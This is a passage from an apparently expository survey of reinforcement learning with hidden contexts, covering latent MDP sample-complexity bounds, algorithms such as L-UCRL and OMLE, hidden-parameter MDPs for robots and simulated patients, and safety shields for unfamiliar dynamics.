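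Most of these results also require a small, finite set of states. The function class lets the agent generalize across contexts, but the bounds still grow with the number of states. Dividing each of the four numbers in the cart-pole problem into 100 levels gives 100 million states. There are about $10^{30}$ possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, so the bounds are too large to be useful for an agent that learns from a game screen. Deng and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but only if someone supplies the right features in advance. Levy and colleagues suggest extending OPO-CMDP to problems in which a few hidden states produce complicated observations.

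## Why is learning harder when the context stays hidden?

An agent that observes the context can match each episode to the MDP that produced it. If the context is hidden, the agent has to learn several MDPs from unlabelled episodes, and the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with the number of contexts.

### The latent MDP

A latent MDP is a contextual MDP with $M$ contexts that the agent never observes, not even after the episode. The agent also does not initially know the $M$ MDPs or how likely each context is.

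The agent's target is $V_{\text{hist}}$, the highest expected return of any history-dependent policy, and its regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_{\text{hist}} - J(\pi_k)\big].$$

This benchmark also has to infer the context, so the half point lost on the first guess in the coin example no longer counts as regret, and the average regret per episode can shrink to zero.

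Data without context labels can be ambiguous. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 in half of all episodes. The reward may be random in every context, in which case remembering the first result is useless. Or the action may always give the reward in half of the contexts and never in the others, in which case the agent should remember the first result and act on it. The agent can tell these cases apart by trying the action twice in the same episode, but in larger problems it may not know which steps to compare.

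### A lock that gives no feedback

Kwon and colleagues prove that some latent MDPs take at least on the order of

$$\left(\frac{SA}{M}\right)^{M}\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to learn, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and the agent wants a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Their example works like a combination lock.

Suppose there are three equally likely contexts, 10 actions and three steps. The combination is a sequence of actions $a_1, a_2, a_3$. On each of the first two steps, the agent either advances or falls into a dead end, where it stays without reward until the episode ends.

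| Context | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only $a_1$ advances | Only $a_2$ advances | Only $a_3$ earns 1 |
| 2 | Every action advances | Every action except $a_2$ advances | No reward |
| 3 | Every action except $a_1$ advances | Only $a_2$ advances | No reward |

On the first step, $a_1$ leads to the dead end in context 3, and any other action leads there in context 1. Either way, the agent fails in exactly one of the three contexts. On the second step, it again fails in exactly one of the two that remain. So whatever the agent does, a third of its episodes fail on the first step, a third fail on the second and a third reach the last step. All 999 wrong combinations produce these same frequencies and no reward, so trying one rules out only that one. The agent may have to try most of the 1,000 combinations, and each of them several times, because even the right one earns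 a reward only in context 1.

An agent that saw the context would open the lock quickly. In context 1, advancing on the first step proves that the first action was right, so the agent can find the combination one entry at a time. This takes at most 30 episodes in context 1, or about 90 episodes overall.

With $M$ contexts the lock has $M$ steps and $A^M$ combinations. Kwon and colleagues change the base from $A$ to $SA/M$ by replacing each state with a branching tree of states, which gives the agent about $SA/M$ routes at each stage. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from a noisier reward. Every combination now gives a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac12$, except that the right one does so with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in context 1. The agent needs many repetitions to detect such a small difference.

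The table shows how fast the bound grows when $SA = 50$, ignoring constants.

| Contexts | $(SA/M)^M$ | Divided by $\varepsilon^2$, for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 980 million |

The lock is hard to learn even though every transition in it is deterministic. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* that exponential lower bounds hold even when all contexts share the same transitions and differ only in their rewards.

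The horizon matters less in latent MDPs than in general POMDPs, where learning can take on the order of $A^H$ episodes, which is impractical when episodes are long. For latent MDPs with deterministic transitions and rewards, Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about $H(SA)^M$ episodes, apart from a factor that is polynomial in $M$. It repeats each sequence of actions until it has probably seen every possible outcome. With 10 equally likely contexts, this takes about 29 repetitions on average. If the same sequence leads to two different outcomes, each outcome rules out at least one context. This can happen at most $M - 1$ times along any path, which limits how many distinct situations the agent has to explore. In 2021 it was an open question whether a similar guarantee was possible with random transitions.

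### Learning the context after the episode

Suppose the agent is told the context as soon as the episode ends. It can't use the context to choose its actions in that episode, but it can still learn from it. If the agent fails on the first step of the lock and is then told that it was in context 1, it knows that its first action was wrong, so it can again find the combination one entry at a time.

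This kind of information is often available. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Wang and Du, 2022) gives the example of a maze in which the context is the goal's location.

Kwon and colleagues' algorithm for this case, L-UCRL, repeats four steps:

1. **Estimate.** For each context, the agent estimates the transitions and rewards from the episodes it has filed under that context.
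2. **Add a bonus.** It adds an extra reward of $H\min\big(1, \sqrt{\kappa/N_m(s,a)}\big)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ in context $m$, where $N_m(s,a)$ is the number of times it has done so and $\kappa$ is a constant. There is a similar bonus for contexts that have rarely come up.
3. **Plan and play.** It computes a good history-dependent policy for this optimistic model and follows it for one episode.
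4. **File.** It learns the true context and adds the episode to that context's data.

Many algorithms for ordinary MDPs use such a bonus, but here the policy must not observe it. The bonus differs between contexts, so observing it would reveal the context, and the planner would produce a policy that relies on information it will never have. L-UCRL therefore makes the bonus a hidden reward, which counts towards the planned return but is invisible to the policy.

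The regret of L-UCRL is at most about $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{MAK}$. This bound grows with the square root of the number of contexts, $M$, so it is about three times as large with 10 contexts as with one.

Zhou and colleagues improve the bound further. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, L-UCRL's regret is about $\sqrt{MS^2AHK}$, and theirs is at most about $\sqrt{M\Gamma SAK}$ plus a term that hardly grows with $K$. Here $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. In a maze with 100 squares and episodes of 100 steps, where $\Gamma$ is at most 4, the main term is 50 times smaller. They also prove that the factor $\sqrt{M}$ is necessary. Both results concern only the number of episodes and assume that a separate program does the planning, which is hard even when the latent MDP is known.

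### A weak hint at the start

A dialogue system may know a little about a user before the conversation begins, but not enough to identify the user's type. Kwon and colleagues (2023) study such hints. They assume that any two different beliefs about the context imply noticeably different probabilities for the hint.

Giving the agent a hint before the episode rather than after it raises the best achievable return, because the agent can act on the hint, but it also makes that return harder to learn. If the agent ignores the hint while acting and uses it afterwards to help sort its data, its regret relative to the best policy that ignores hints grows as $\sqrt{K}$. The best policy that uses hints is harder to match because it may behave differently for every hint, and a model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong for a hint that appears once in a hundred episodes.

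The paper's solution is to explore with policies that ignore the hint and then switch to one that uses it. A rough calculation shows what this costs. After $n$ episodes of exploration, the model's error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the total loss over $K$ episodes is about

$$n + \frac{K}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The best choice of $n$ and the resulting loss are both of order $K^{2/3}$. For a million episodes, $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000, while $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general until the number of episodes is exponential in $M$. But even a weak hint removes the exponential dependence on $M$ from the regret.

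### Sorting episodes without labels

If the contexts behave differently enough, the agent can work out the labels. With a separation of $\delta$, any two contexts differ by at least $\delta$ for every action in every state, so every step gives some evidence about the context. Over a long episode, the evidence adds up until only one context fits. The lock has no such separation, because contexts 1 and 2 respond to $a_1$ in the same way on the first step.

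Hallak's clustering scheme needs very long episodes because it estimates a separate model from each one. If the $M$ models are well separated at every state and action, much shorter episodes can be enough, because the agent only has to decide which model produced the episode. But the agent doesn't have these models yet, and estimating them requires knowing which model produced each episode.

Kwon and colleagues handle this by starting from a rough model. At the end of each episode, the agent uses its current estimates to compute a belief over contexts, then counts each transition toward every context in proportion to that belief. If the belief is 90% in context 1 and 10% in context 2, each transition adds 0.9 to the count for context 1 and 0.1 to the count for context 2. This is a version of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting mixtures. The rest of L-UCRL stays the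 same. If the initial model is accurate enough and the episodes are long enough, the regret is of the same order as when the agent is told the true contexts.

Kwon and colleagues tested how much the initial model matters. They generated random latent MDPs with 7 contexts, 15 states, 3 actions and 30 steps, in which most actions earned nothing, and averaged the results over 10 runs. When L-UCRL received the true context after each episode, it found the optimal policy. It did just as well with inferred contexts and a good initial model, but with a random initial model it got stuck on a wrong model and a worse policy. EM can get stuck because it improves its current model in small steps. For example, if it has merged two contexts into one and split a third in two, every small correction may make the fit worse.

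In another experiment that started with a good model, the model improved more slowly when separation was smaller or episodes were shorter, but the policy kept improving steadily. Kwon and colleagues suspect that a good policy needs accurate predictions of what will happen in an episode, but not accurate values for every parameter.

The agent still needs a good first model. Kwon and colleagues propose learning to predict short sequences of events from the events just before them, which doesn't require labels. The agent then uses these predictions to cluster longer episodes. They tested this on small problems with 3 contexts, 7 states and 2 actions, using a million episodes of 4 steps, which is a lot for problems of this size, and another 5,000 episodes of 20 to 80 steps. The method worked when the contexts were well separated but failed when $\delta$ was below 0.1 (0.2 on the paper's scale,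 which runs from 0 to 2). Longer episodes made the labels more reliable, but the main cause of failure was the prediction step, which needs more data when the contexts are similar.

Researchers have made more progress on sorting when the agent takes no actions. *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (Lee, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences of states from several unknown sources, such as the browsing histories of different kinds of user. Its method turns each sequence into a list of transition frequencies, groups similar lists, and reassigns each sequence once to the source that makes it most likely. The method needs no initial model, and its error rate is close to the best possible.

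Lee and colleagues also prove that sorting every sequence correctly requires each sequence's length to be at least proportional to $(\log T)/D$, where $T$ is the number of sequences and $D$ measures how much the sources differ. The length grows with $T$ because a larger collection is more likely to contain misleading sequences. Going from a thousand sequences to a million doubles this minimum. A difference between two sources counts towards $D$ only in proportion to how often the sequence visits the states where that difference appears. In a latent MDP, the agent's policy determines which states it visits, so the agent may have to find the informative states before it can sort any sequences.

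### How long episodes have to be

Chen and colleagues determine almost exactly how long episodes must be for separation to help. The threshold is about

$$H_\star \approx \frac{\log(M/\varepsilon)}{\delta^2}.$$

An algorithm can learn every latent MDP with separation $\delta$ from a polynomial number of episodes if the episodes are somewhat longer than this length, but no algorithm can if they are shorter by more than a constant factor.

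With 10 contexts, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the threshold is $\ln(100)/0.04$, or about 115 steps. The table gives other thresholds for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, again ignoring constants.

| Contexts | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 75 | 300 |
| 10 | 18 | 115 | 461 |
| 100 | 28 | 173 | 691 |

When $\delta = 0.2$, multiplying the number of contexts by ten adds only about 58 steps to each episode, but halving the separation makes the episodes four times as long.

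The threshold is roughly the time it takes to identify the context. By the earlier bound, the chance of misidentifying it after $n$ steps is at most $Me^{-\delta^2 n/2}$. This bound equals $\varepsilon$ when $n = 2\ln(M/\varepsilon)/\delta^2$, which is twice the threshold. In the example, 230 steps are enough to bring the chance of misidentification below 10%.

To prove that shorter episodes aren't enough, Chen and colleagues convert a hard problem, such as the lock, into a separated one. They split each context into many versions and add an extra signal to the observations, with slightly different probabilities in each version. Any two versions then differ by at least $\delta$ at every step, as separation requires. But they choose the versions so that, over a short episode, the signals from one original context look almost exactly like those from another, and the agent still learns almost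 nothing about the combination.

For longer episodes, Chen and colleagues use optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE). The algorithm keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one. From these it picks the model and policy with the highest predicted return, considering only pairs for which the early part of an episode would reveal the context. It then collects an episode using a version of that policy with added exploration, and discards the models that no longer fit. Because OMLE doesn't start from a single model, it doesn't need a good initial estimate.

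OMLE needs episodes with more steps than it takes to identify the context. A related result for *decodable* latent MDPs helps to explain why. In these, the first $N$ states and actions always reveal the context to somebody who knows the model. The learner doesn't know the model yet, so to assign a transition to the right context, it needs enough evidence either before or after that transition. Suppose $N = 20$. In an episode of 30 steps, a transition in the middle has only about 15 steps on each side, which is too few. In an episode of 40 steps, every transition has about 20 steps on at least one side. Chen and colleagues prove that $2N$ steps are enough, and that much shorter episodes are not. With 10 actions, $N = 20$ and 30 steps, some families of these MDPs take on the order of a billion episodes to learn.

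A polynomial number of episodes can still be very large. The guarantee for OMLE requires episodes of at least $10\ln(MS/\varepsilon\delta)/\delta^2$ steps and on the order of $M^2S^4A^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With 10 contexts, 10 states, 5 actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, that is more than 2,100 steps per episode and about $5 \times 10^{22}$ episodes. The exponential lower bound for a latent MDP of this size was about a billion. The polynomial guarantee is smaller only with many more contexts and states. OMLE must also search all plausible models and policies, which may be infeasible even with enough data.

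### Learning without separation

Until 2024, known algorithms for latent MDPs with random transitions either assumed some special structure or needed a number of episodes exponential in the horizon. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, removed both limitations. They assume only that the number of contexts, $M$, is small and that the horizon is longer than $2M$. The contexts can be arbitrarily similar, so the agent may never learn which one it was in.

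This is possible because the agent needs only a model that predicts what would happen under any policy, not a label for each episode. Two models that make the same predictions are equally good for choosing a policy. The agent can find such a model without trying every policy through *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data from one policy to predict the results of another.

In an ordinary MDP, this works if the old policy visits everything that the new one would. Suppose the new policy takes some action in some state in 20% of episodes, while the old policy did so in only 1%, a ratio of 20. The largest such ratio over all steps, states and actions is called the coverage coefficient. If it is 20, a model's prediction error for the new policy is at most about 20 times its error on the old data, apart from a factor that depends on the horizon.

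An agent can explore by looking for a policy on which two plausible models disagree. Both models fit the old data, so they must disagree about something that the earlier policies rarely reached. With enough data per round, running the new policy at least doubles the probability of reaching some such situation. A probability of 0.001 can double only nine times without exceeding 1, so the search has to end.

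In a latent MDP, a learner has to compare what happens across several steps of the same episode. If an action is rewarded in half of all episodes, any single step looks the same whether the reward is random or depends on the context, and the learner needs pairs of steps to tell the difference. Kwon and colleagues show that with $M$ contexts, it is enough to match the probabilities of what happens at every combination of up to $2M - 1$ steps. For two contexts, that means combinations of up to three steps, however long the episode.

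Their algorithm, LMDP-OMLE, works as follows:

1. **Find a disagreement.** It looks for a memoryless policy for which two plausible models predict different results. If there is none, it stops.
2. **Combine policies.** It adds this policy to a list and runs policies that switch between members of the list at up to $2M - 1$ chosen steps, sometimes with a random action at the switch. One policy may be good at reaching a certain state and another at getting from there to the next, so switching between them covers combinations that neither would reach alone.
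3. **Discard models.** It drops the models that don't fit the new data, and repeats.

When the algorithm stops, it plans a history-dependent policy in any one of the remaining models. Kwon and colleagues prove that if two models agree closely enough for every memoryless policy, they also nearly agree for every history-dependent one. The algorithm can therefore search only among memoryless policies, even though the best policy needs memory. This greatly reduces the search, because the number of history-dependent policies is doubly exponential in the horizon.

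The agent doesn't know which episodes came from which context, so it can't measure its coverage in each one. It doesn't need to, because the proof shows that coverage must double somewhere in every round.

Apart from smaller factors, the number of episodes is about

$$\frac{(M^4S^6A^4H^7)^{2M-1}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a fixed number of contexts, this is polynomial in the horizon, which answers the question that was open in 2021. The exponent must depend on $M$, because the combination lock is a latent MDP without separation. The lock has only $M$ steps, but adding idle steps at the end makes it long enough for LMDP-OMLE without making it easier to solve.

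The bound is again far too large to be useful in practice. With 2 contexts, 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the expression in brackets is $10^{17}$ and its cube is $10^{51}$, while $A^H$, the number of possible action sequences, is only about 10 million. The new bound is smaller than $A^H$ only for episodes of more than about 100 steps, when both are far too large. It does show that long episodes don't by themselves make latent MDPs intractable.

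More recently, Zhang, Amin and colleagues (November 2026) showed in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* how accurately an agent can recover the parameters of a POMDP, even when there are more hidden states than observations. A latent MDP is a POMDP of this kind, but their proof assumes that the hidden state keeps moving among all its possible values, whereas the context in a latent MDP stays fixed.

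### Are practical families this hard?

The lower bound concerns the hardest latent MDP of a given size, and the lock is very unusual because every wrong combination looks equally bad and the only reward comes at the end. A simulated robot's unknown mass, by contrast, affects most of its movements, so almost any behaviour provides evidence about the mass, and the robot earns reward for walking a little better. This is probably why the encoders of Hwang, Ndir and others can learn to infer such contexts from ordinary amounts of experience.

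The theory also assumes that nobody knows the context, which is rarely true in a simulator. Training in a simulator resembles the case in which the agent finds out the context after each episode, so the exponential bound doesn't apply. The trained policy still has to infer the context at test time, which lowers its return within the episode but doesn't add millions of training episodes.

Much practical work uses the theory's model but not its algorithms. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026), for example, assumes that each episode has one fixed task from a finite set. It defines the exact belief over these tasks but in practice replaces it with the output of a learned encoder. Such methods are no longer guaranteed to work in every latent MDP.

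Hidden contexts are a more serious obstacle when an agent learns directly from people. A website's operator may never find out what type of visitor it had, and most visits are short. Xie and colleagues' cancer model has 65 visits per patient. With 10 patient types and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold $\log(M/\varepsilon)/\delta^2$ would be below 65 only if the separation $\delta$ were at least 0.27, ignoring constants. The types would have to differ by that much at every visit and under every treatment, but patients who respond differently to a drug may look the same while they aren't taking it. Learning could still be easy for a particular patient population, but separation alone wouldn't guarantee it.

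## What is gained when the hidden context is a small set of physical parameters?

Unlike the combination lock, an unfamiliar bat reveals something about its weight and length each time a robot swings it. Finale Doshi-Velez and George Konidaris modeled such cases in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, posted in 2013 and published in a conference version in 2016.

In a hidden-parameter MDP, the context is a short vector of numbers $\theta$, such as the bat's weight and length:

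$$\theta \sim P_\Theta, \qquad s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s, a, \theta), \qquad r = R(s, a).$$

The parameters $\theta$ affect the dynamics but not the reward function. The agent never observes $\theta$, but it knows when $\theta$ changes, for example because it has picked up a new bat. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris call the period between two changes an *instance* of the task. An instance can last several episodes, so the agent can use one episode to prepare for the next, which zero-shot policy transfer doesn't allow.

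### Why a few transitions can be enough

Suppose a robot pushes a block across a frictionless table. A force $f$ gives a block of mass $m$ an acceleration of $f/m$. If a push of 10 newtons produces an acceleration of 5 m/s², the mass is 2 kg, and the robot can predict the effect of any push from any position. An agent that treated the block as an unknown MDP would have to try many pushes in many states.

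When several parameters are unknown, each transition provides one measurement for each state variable they affect. An agent might therefore need only two or three well-chosen transitions to estimate four parameters that affect two state variables. Noise increases the number of transitions needed, but the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ similar measurements, so 100 measurements reduce it to a tenth of the error from one.

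The estimate doesn't have to be exact if the dynamics change smoothly with $\theta$. A 1% error in the mass changes the predicted accelerations by about 1%, and a policy for that slightly wrong mass usually still works well. The agent may never be able to tell 2.00 kg from 2.01 kg, but it has little reason to, so it doesn't need a separation between contexts.

All this assumes that the agent knows how $\theta$ affects the dynamics. If nobody has a reliable formula, the agent has to learn the relationship from earlier instances.

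### A weighted sum of shared effects

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris model each change in the state as a weighted sum. For one state variable and one action, it is

$$\Delta s = f_1(s) + \sum_{k=2}^{K} z_k\, w_k\, f_k(s) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The function $f_1$ describes an average instance, and each of the others describes one way in which instances can differ. These functions are the same for all instances, as are the switches $z_k$, which are 1 if a factor matters for this variable and action and 0 otherwise. Only the weights $w_k$ are specific to an instance, and they play the role of $\theta$.

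The functions could have almost any shape, so the model uses *Gaussian processes*, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process estimates a function's value between measured points and how uncertain that estimate is. For the switches, the model uses a distribution called the Indian buffet process, which sets no limit on the number of factors but gives more probability to explanations in which a few factors account for most of the variation, so nobody has to choose $K$ in advance.

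Learning takes four steps:

1. The agent collects transitions from several instances and records which instance each came from.
2. It uses Gaussian processes to estimate what would have happened in every instance at the same set of states, so that the instances are comparable.
3. It repeatedly re-estimates the functions, the switches and the weights, each time holding the other two fixed.
4. In a new instance, it keeps the functions and switches and updates only the weights.

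The last step is fast because the belief about the weights is always a normal distribution. With a single unknown weight $w$, the agent needs to store only two numbers, $P$ and $h$. $P$ is one divided by the variance of the belief, and the current estimate of $w$ is $h/P$. Let $y$ be the observed change minus $f_1(s)$, let $f$ be the value of the factor's function in the current state, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise. Each transition then gives

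$$P \leftarrow P + \frac{f^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \frac{f\,y}{\sigma^2}.$$

The table follows three transitions with $\sigma = 0.2$.

| Transition | $f$ | $y$ | $P$ | $h$ | Estimate of $w$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.25 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 32.25 | 27.5 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 32.25 | 27.5 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

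The first two transitions remove most of the uncertainty about the parameters. The third provides no further information because the factor has no effect in that state, so the observed change must be noise. How quickly the agent identifies the parameters therefore depends on which states it visits.

An ideal agent would account for its uncertainty about the hidden parameters $\theta$ when it plans, but that is as hard as planning with a belief in general. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's agent instead plans as if its current estimate of $\theta$ were correct, so it never takes an action just to learn more about $\theta$.

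### Cart-pole and acrobot

In the cart-pole experiment, the pole's mass and length varied. The model learned from seven combinations, then used 50 transitions from each of 25 combinations to estimate its weights. Its mean squared error in predicting changes in the pole's angular velocity was about a sixth that of a single Gaussian process trained on all the data, and a fifteenth that of one trained only on the 50 new transitions. It predicted the cart's position and the pole's angle almost no better than these baselines did, as expected, because the next position and angle depend only on their current values and speeds.

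The model consistently learned four factors, counting the average one, although only two physical quantities varied. One factor rose with both mass and length, probably because the equations often multiply the two, and another rose with mass alone. The learned numbers may not correspond one-to-one to physical parameters, but control doesn't require them to.

Cart-pole tested only predictions, since the best policy was the same for all these poles. To test control, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris used acrobot, a double pendulum that has to swing itself upright using a motor at its middle joint. A policy for one pair of masses usually does badly with another. After training on eight pairs, the agent came close to the best possible performance by its second episode with a given pair and reached or nearly reached it by the fifth. An agent that started from an average model took 15 episodes. However,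 the 16 test pairs included all eight training pairs, so only half of the test contexts were new.

### Making the parameters an input

In a weighted sum, doubling a weight doubles its effect in every state. The effects of physical parameters often don't scale this way. In the cart-pole equations, for example, the pole's mass appears in a denominator along with a function of the pole's angle, and no finite weighted sum can reproduce this exactly.

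Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, therefore made the hidden parameters an input to a neural network, together with the state and action:

$$s' \approx \hat T(s, a, w) + \varepsilon.$$

This also made it possible to learn from whatever data exist. The original method needed data from the same states and actions in every training instance, which is feasible with robots but not with patients.

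The network is a *Bayesian neural network*, which has a probability distribution over its connection weights instead of a single value for each. Samples from this distribution give similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones where they are scarce. In one demonstration, the predictions were three times as uncertain in a region that the agent had visited only in the other type of instance. The network had learned that experience there might not apply to the current instance. It took about 8 hours to run 300 episodes of a simple navigation task, while Gaussian processes took almost 70 hours.

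In a new instance, the agent plays one exploratory episode and adjusts $w$, a vector of five numbers, until the network's predictions fit what happened. It then alternates small updates to $w$ and to the network. If the agent changes the network too quickly, the network's predictions stop depending on $w$. Finally, the agent trains a policy on hundreds of episodes simulated by the network.

On three tasks, Killian and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives: a network that combines its outputs in a weighted sum, one average model for all instances, a model trained from scratch on the new instance, and a version of DQN without a model.

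In the navigation task, the agent had to get around a wall to a goal. The two types of instance differed in the position of the wall, the direction of the wind and whether "north" moved the agent up or down. After one exploratory episode, the new method did better than all four alternatives, while DQN made no progress in ten episodes. The weighted sum also learned a good policy, but a less consistent one, probably because it was harder to train than the network with $w$ as an input. A weighted sum can describe this task, since with only two sets of dynamics it could give each its own function and set the other's weight to zero.

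In acrobot, where the lengths and masses of both links varied, the new method found an optimal policy after one episode, and the other model-based methods needed two.

The hardest task was treating simulated patients with HIV. Every five days, the agent observed six blood markers and prescribed either, both or neither of two classes of drug. The patients differed in 22 parameters, such as the rates at which cells became infected and died. After training on five patients, the new method found the best policy after one episode with a new patient. The weighted sum came second and the average model third. A single episode was far too little data to train a model from scratch.

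Adapting after one episode is less impressive than it sounds, because an episode represents 1,000 days of treatment. The agent explores for that long, then starts again with the same patient in the original unhealthy state. In a real clinic, it would have to adapt during the first course of treatment. The experiment still shows that five numbers can summarize a patient well enough to guide good treatment, at least if real patients obey similar equations.

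### Hidden goals

The original definition covers a robot that doesn't know how heavy a package is, but not one that doesn't know where to deliver it. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Petroski Such and Karaletsos, 2020) lets the hidden parameters affect the rewards as well. This brings the model closer to the general contextual MDP, but the context is still a vector that the agent can infer from experience.

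Two ways of representing the hidden context have been tried. The *joint* version uses a single vector for everything, and the *structured* version uses one vector for the dynamics and another for the rewards. The structured version should need fewer training contexts. If three properties can each take 10 values, there are 1,000 combinations, but a model that learns each property separately may need to see only 30 values. But the structured version requires the designer to know during training which properties vary.

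Perez and colleagues tested this on the simulated robot Ant. One of its four legs didn't work, and it earned reward for moving in one of eight directions, but the agent wasn't told which leg or which direction. They kept one direction for a later test and trained on 12 of the remaining 28 combinations of leg and direction. During a test episode, the agent updated its estimate of the hidden vectors every 10 steps. To choose an action, it simulated hundreds of possible action sequences, refined the best ones and carried out the first action of the resulting sequence before planning again.

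On five new combinations, the joint and structured versions both collected more reward than PEARL, a method that also infers a hidden vector but learns a policy without a model of the environment. They used less than a tenth of PEARL's training data. The two versions did equally well on these combinations, but the structured one was better when the direction itself was new. The first-episode comparison is a little unfair to PEARL, which is meant to gather experience for an episode or two before performing well.

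An agent can infer a hidden mass from how things move, but it can infer this kind of hidden goal only from rewards. A robot that receives rewards in the simulator but not after deployment therefore couldn't find out where to go.

### Learning from the true parameters in a simulator

In a simulator, engineers can use the true parameters as training labels. Kumar and colleagues did this in 2021 with *rapid motor adaptation* (RMA), a widely used method for legged robots. Murillo-González and Liu (2025), in *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning*, describe its two stages:

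1. An encoder compresses the true parameters into a short vector, and a policy learns to act on this vector and the current state.
2. A second network learns to produce the same vector from a window of recent states and actions.

The deployed robot uses the second network and the policy, so it no longer needs the true parameters. A 2022 version for two-legged robots adds a third stage, in which the policy trains further with the estimated vector and learns to cope with errors in that estimate.

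*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with the Dreamer agent. A network with memory estimates the parameters from the states and actions so far and passes the estimate to the world model. The world model then makes its own estimate, which it passes to the policy. Both estimates are trained to match the true parameter values.

The table shows average returns over three training runs of two million steps. In the last two tasks, the parameters also affect the reward. In the sorting task, for instance, heavy objects belong on the left and light ones on the right.

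| Task | Hidden parameter | PrivilegedDreamer | DreamerV2 | SAC | RMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Friction | 766 | 716 | 475 | 75 |
| Pendulum | Mass | 563 | 289 | 455 | 517 |
| Throwing | Mass of the ball | 789 | 706 | 946 | 625 |
| Sorting | Mass of the object | 555 | 168 | 75 | 82 |
| Point mass | Strength of two motors | 670 | 488 | 393 | 545 |
| Mean | | 669 | 473 | 469 | 369 |

PrivilegedDreamer's mean return was 41% above that of ordinary Dreamer, and the difference was largest in the sorting task, where the goal depends on the mass. Its estimates of the physical parameters came within 5% of the true values after a few steps. The separate estimator seems essential. When Byrd and colleagues removed it but still trained the world model to predict the parameters and gave the policy that prediction, the mean return was 473, the same as without any of these changes.

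The results are weaker evidence about RMA, because Byrd and colleagues suspect it needed more than two million steps. In the throwing task, SAC did best without estimating anything. Byrd and colleagues think the model's errors built up as it predicted the ball's flight. They didn't test a version of their agent that receives the true parameters throughout, so it isn't clear how much the remaining estimation errors reduced the return.

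### Avoiding accidents with unfamiliar dynamics

Before the agent has identified the parameters, its predictions may be wrong enough to cause an accident. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adds a cost for unsafe events to the hidden-parameter MDP and puts a safety filter, called a shield, between the policy and the robot.

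The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions, much as the 2013 model did, but represents the functions with neural networks. It fits the weights to recent transitions by least squares. When the robot is close to an obstacle, the shield predicts where several actions suggested by the policy would lead and rejects those that would bring the robot too close.

The required distance depends on how accurate past predictions were. The shield uses *conformal prediction*, which in its basic form ranks past errors and picks a threshold that a new error should rarely exceed. With 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the threshold is the 99th smallest error. The margin grows if the robot's predictions get worse in unfamiliar conditions. The shield's adaptive version also adjusts the threshold as conditions change.

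If these margins fail with probability at most $\delta$, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1 - \delta)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps on which the shield can't find a safe action. With $\delta = 2\%$ and $\bar\epsilon = 5\%$, the bound is 6.9%. Because nobody knows $\bar\epsilon$ in advance, an engineer can't rely on this bound as a guarantee before deployment.

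Two kinds of simulated robot trained with gravity, friction, mass and other properties set to between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values. They were then tested with more obstacles and with values outside this range, between 0.15 and 2.5 times normal. The shield, combined with a training method that penalizes risky actions, balanced return and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods were given the true parameters. The shield checked actions on 7 to 29% of steps and made episodes take 5 to 45% longer to run.

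### When different parameters look the same

The frictionless block was easy because it had only one unknown. With friction, a push of force $f$ produces an acceleration of

$$a = \frac{f}{m} - \mu g,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g \approx 10$ m/s². If a push of 10 newtons gives an acceleration of 3 m/s², the block could weigh 2 kg with $\mu = 0.2$, or 1.25 kg with $\mu = 0.5$. Repeating the push a thousand times would not help. A push of 20 newtons would, because it gives 8 m/s² in the first case and 11 in the second.

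Parameters are *identifiable* if different values lead to different observable behaviour. As the block shows, this can depend on the agent's actions as well as the system. Parameters don't always need to be identifiable. A robot that only ever pushes with 10 newtons can predict everything it needs to without separating mass from friction, but the ambiguity becomes a problem when the robot starts to push harder.

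Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, designed a method that explores to resolve such ambiguities. It uses *Fisher information*, which measures how much a small change in a parameter would change the probabilities of what the robot observes. For two parameters, let $F_{11}$ and $F_{22}$ be the information about each and $F_{12}$ the overlap between them. The information about the first that the second can't explain away is

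$$F_{11} - \frac{F_{12}^2}{F_{22}}.$$

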